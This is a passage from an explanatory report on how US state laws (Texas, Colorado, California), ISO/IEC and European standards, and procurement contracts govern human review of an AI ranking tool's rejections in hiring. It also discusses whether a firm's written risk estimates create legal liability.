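A legislature can also reward firms for following a voluntary framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a firm a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The Act mainly prohibits intentional wrongs, such as using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so a firm whose ranking tool is accidentally biased may never need the defence.

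The Texas Act refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so if NIST revises it, the conditions for the defence can change without a vote in Texas. NIST's framework also doesn't prescribe a degree of human involvement, so a firm can't show that it complies just by involving a person.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar incentive but never took effect. It would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination and given a defence to firms that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. xAI challenged the Act in court, and LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge suspended its enforcement. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which omits the defence. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law also drops the general duty of care and the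 annual impact assessments.

The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. If software materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan or similar opportunity, and the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the software's output. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the output.

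For the hiring firm, this means someone has to read the application itself, not just the score. If 5% of the 950 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the firm would need about eight hours per vacancy. The firm would struggle to call that commercially unreasonable, since spending two minutes on every rejected application would take about 32 hours. But the Act doesn't define the phrase, and a firm with thousands of requests might have a better argument.

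Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, so penalties could reach $19 million if a court counted each of the 950 applicants separately. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, but can skip this step if the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

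The implementing rules were still in draft in late October. The state had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this statement doesn't bind anyone, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

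California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day, but they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter in California understands the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to decide, the decision falls outside those rules. In Colorado, the same involvement doesn't exempt the firm, because the tool's ranking can still influence the recruiter's decision.

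### Technical standards

A technical standard is voluntary until a contract or law requires it. Three documents that deal with human involvement are easy to confuse:

| Document | What it contains | Status | What an organisation can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI across an organisation | Published in 2023 | Obtain a certificate from an independent auditor |
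| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight of AI systems | Draft of November 2025; comments closed on 16 February 2026 | Use it as advice |
| EN 18229-3 | European requirements and guidance on human oversight | Draft dated 30 July 2026 | Prepare for the AI Act |

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for improving them, but not that a recruiter catches wrongful rejections. A buyer that wants to know this should also ask for the results of tests with planted errors.

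*ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, lists ISO/IEC 42105 as a draft international standard. The draft is titled as guidance, and a firm can't be certified for following guidance that sets no requirements. But a buyer could still require a supplier to follow it, and a court could consider it as evidence of good practice.

The European document could have more legal effect. BSI, the British standards body, lists it as "Current" in *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), but the "DC" in its reference number means that it is a draft for public comment. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as applicable to any sector and intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

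It would gain that effect by becoming a harmonised standard, which works like this:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that supports a law.
2. They draft it, consult on it and approve a final text.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
4. An authority must then presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

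The last step is called a presumption of conformity. A developer can ignore the standard and show in some other way that people can oversee its system effectively. But it then has to build that case itself, while a competitor that followed the standard is presumed to comply. The standard is therefore voluntary in law, though many developers will find it the cheapest way to comply. An authority can challenge the presumption with evidence that a particular system falls short.

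A standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is finished and the Commission publishes its reference. Even then, it would help the hiring firm only indirectly, by helping the vendor show that the ranking tool allows effective oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. The firm would still have its own duties under Article 26 and the GDPR. It could, however, make the standard binding on the vendor by requiring compliance in their contract.

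### Preparing for a stricter duty

Suppose the hiring firm decides in December 2026 that a recruiter will read a random 95 of the 950 rejections. The next changes in the law would affect that choice differently in each place where the firm recruits:

| Date | Where | What the firm would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | Australia | Check whether it must disclose its automated decisions |
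| 1 January 2027 | Colorado | Tell applicants about the tool, explain rejections and review them on request where commercially reasonable |
| 1 January 2027 | California, if the regulations cover the firm | Have a recruiter properly consider every application, or meet the duties for automated decisions |
| 2 December 2027 | EU, if the tool is new or someone has substantially modified it | Use a tool that people can oversee effectively, and assign competent people to do it |

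These changes are much easier to make if the tool can already hold a rejection until someone approves it. The firm could then move from 95 reviews to 950 by changing a setting and finding another 28.5 hours of review time per vacancy. Without that feature, it might have to replace the tool.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the feature costs £5,000 at purchase and £30,000 to add later. Buying it early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it exceeds 5,000/30,000, or about 17%. The true threshold is lower because being able to pause the tool is also useful when it goes wrong. The Australian contract template makes a circuit breaker a standard term rather than an optional one, which seems right for the same reason.

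The contract should also settle who pays when the law changes. The Australian template makes the seller comply with new laws and policies that apply to the AI system during the contract. The parties may negotiate over any material expense from extra security requirements, but the seller must meet those requirements straight away. A private buyer could use the same arrangement for human oversight. A small vendor may reasonably refuse an open-ended duty, in which case the parties could cap its costs and let either side end the contract if costs exceed the cap.

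Some changes come from the vendor instead of a legislature. Under the Australian template, the seller needs written approval before changing the underlying model in a way that departs from the agreed requirements. The Colorado law requires developers to notify deployers of material updates and, where applicable, give them instructions for meaningful human review. The hiring firm should ask for both wherever it operates, because a new model can make its test results out of date.

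Contracts can't shift every risk to another party. Colorado voids any contract term between a developer and a deployer that shields either from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination, with an exception that protects a compliant developer whose product the deployer misused. Courts there must divide fault between them. The hiring firm could still buy insurance, but it couldn't ignore a biased ranking and rely on its vendor to pay.

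New rules can also be looser than expected. Firms that prepared for Colorado's 2024 Act built programmes around a duty of care and impact assessments that the state then dropped. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* advises those firms to check whether their programmes need updating before January. Voluntary advice changes too. Bloch, Guyot and Griffith point out in *Governance doesn't stand still* that Australia replaced its safety standard about a year after publishing it. A firm should therefore start early on controls that nearly any rule would require, such as a pause button, but wait for the final text before designing notices and forms.

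Finally, the firm should keep a dated record of the reasons for its choice. A useful entry might note that on 5 December 2026 the head of recruitment chose to have a recruiter read 95 rejections per vacancy, after comparing this with reading all 950. It would also include the versions of the tool and the guidance, the test results, the expected number of wrongful rejections, and a date for reconsidering the choice. Courts judge reasonable care by what an organisation knew or should have known at the time. Without a record, the firm would have to reconstruct its reasoning years later, after the problem had come to light.

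### Whether records create liability

Some managers, and some of their lawyers, would rather not write down these estimates and decisions. Suppose a firm's record estimates that the tool will wrongly reject ten good applicants per vacancy, and notes that the firm decided not to spend 32 hours finding them. An applicant's lawyer could use that record in court to show that the firm foresaw the harm and chose not to spend the time to prevent it, whereas a firm that never made the estimate might only look uninformed.

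Colorado's law gives this worry some support. A firm that knowingly breaks it can lose the 60 days it would otherwise have to fix the violation, and a memo is good evidence of what the firm knew. Crenshaw asks the state to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected failures rather than isolated errors. That would help a firm that documented a problem only if the firm also fixed it.

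The usual reply is that ignorance protects a firm less than it seems to. The tool's logs, e-mails between staff and earlier complaints may show what the firm knew, and a court may hold the firm responsible for what it should have known. Colorado also requires deployers to keep, for at least three years after each decision, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. A firm with no records can't show that its reviewers were trained or that they read the applications.

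This reply is persuasive when the firm acts on what it finds, but weaker when the firm knowingly accepts a risk for defensible reasons, because a jury may still punish it for its candour. The law can reduce that disincentive, as Texas does by giving a defence to firms that discover their own violations through internal review. Without such a rule, a careful firm may sometimes be worse off in court for having written its estimate down. But the applicants are still better off if the firm measures its review process, since it can't improve a process it has never measured.

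The firm can limit the danger by separating facts from guesses in the record, saying what it did about each problem, and explaining why it rejected the alternatives. It can ask a lawyer for confidential advice about its legal position, though copying a lawyer into an ordinary risk assessment usually doesn't make the assessment confidential. Once the firm expects a claim, it must not destroy relevant records, because a court may penalise it for doing so whatever they contained.
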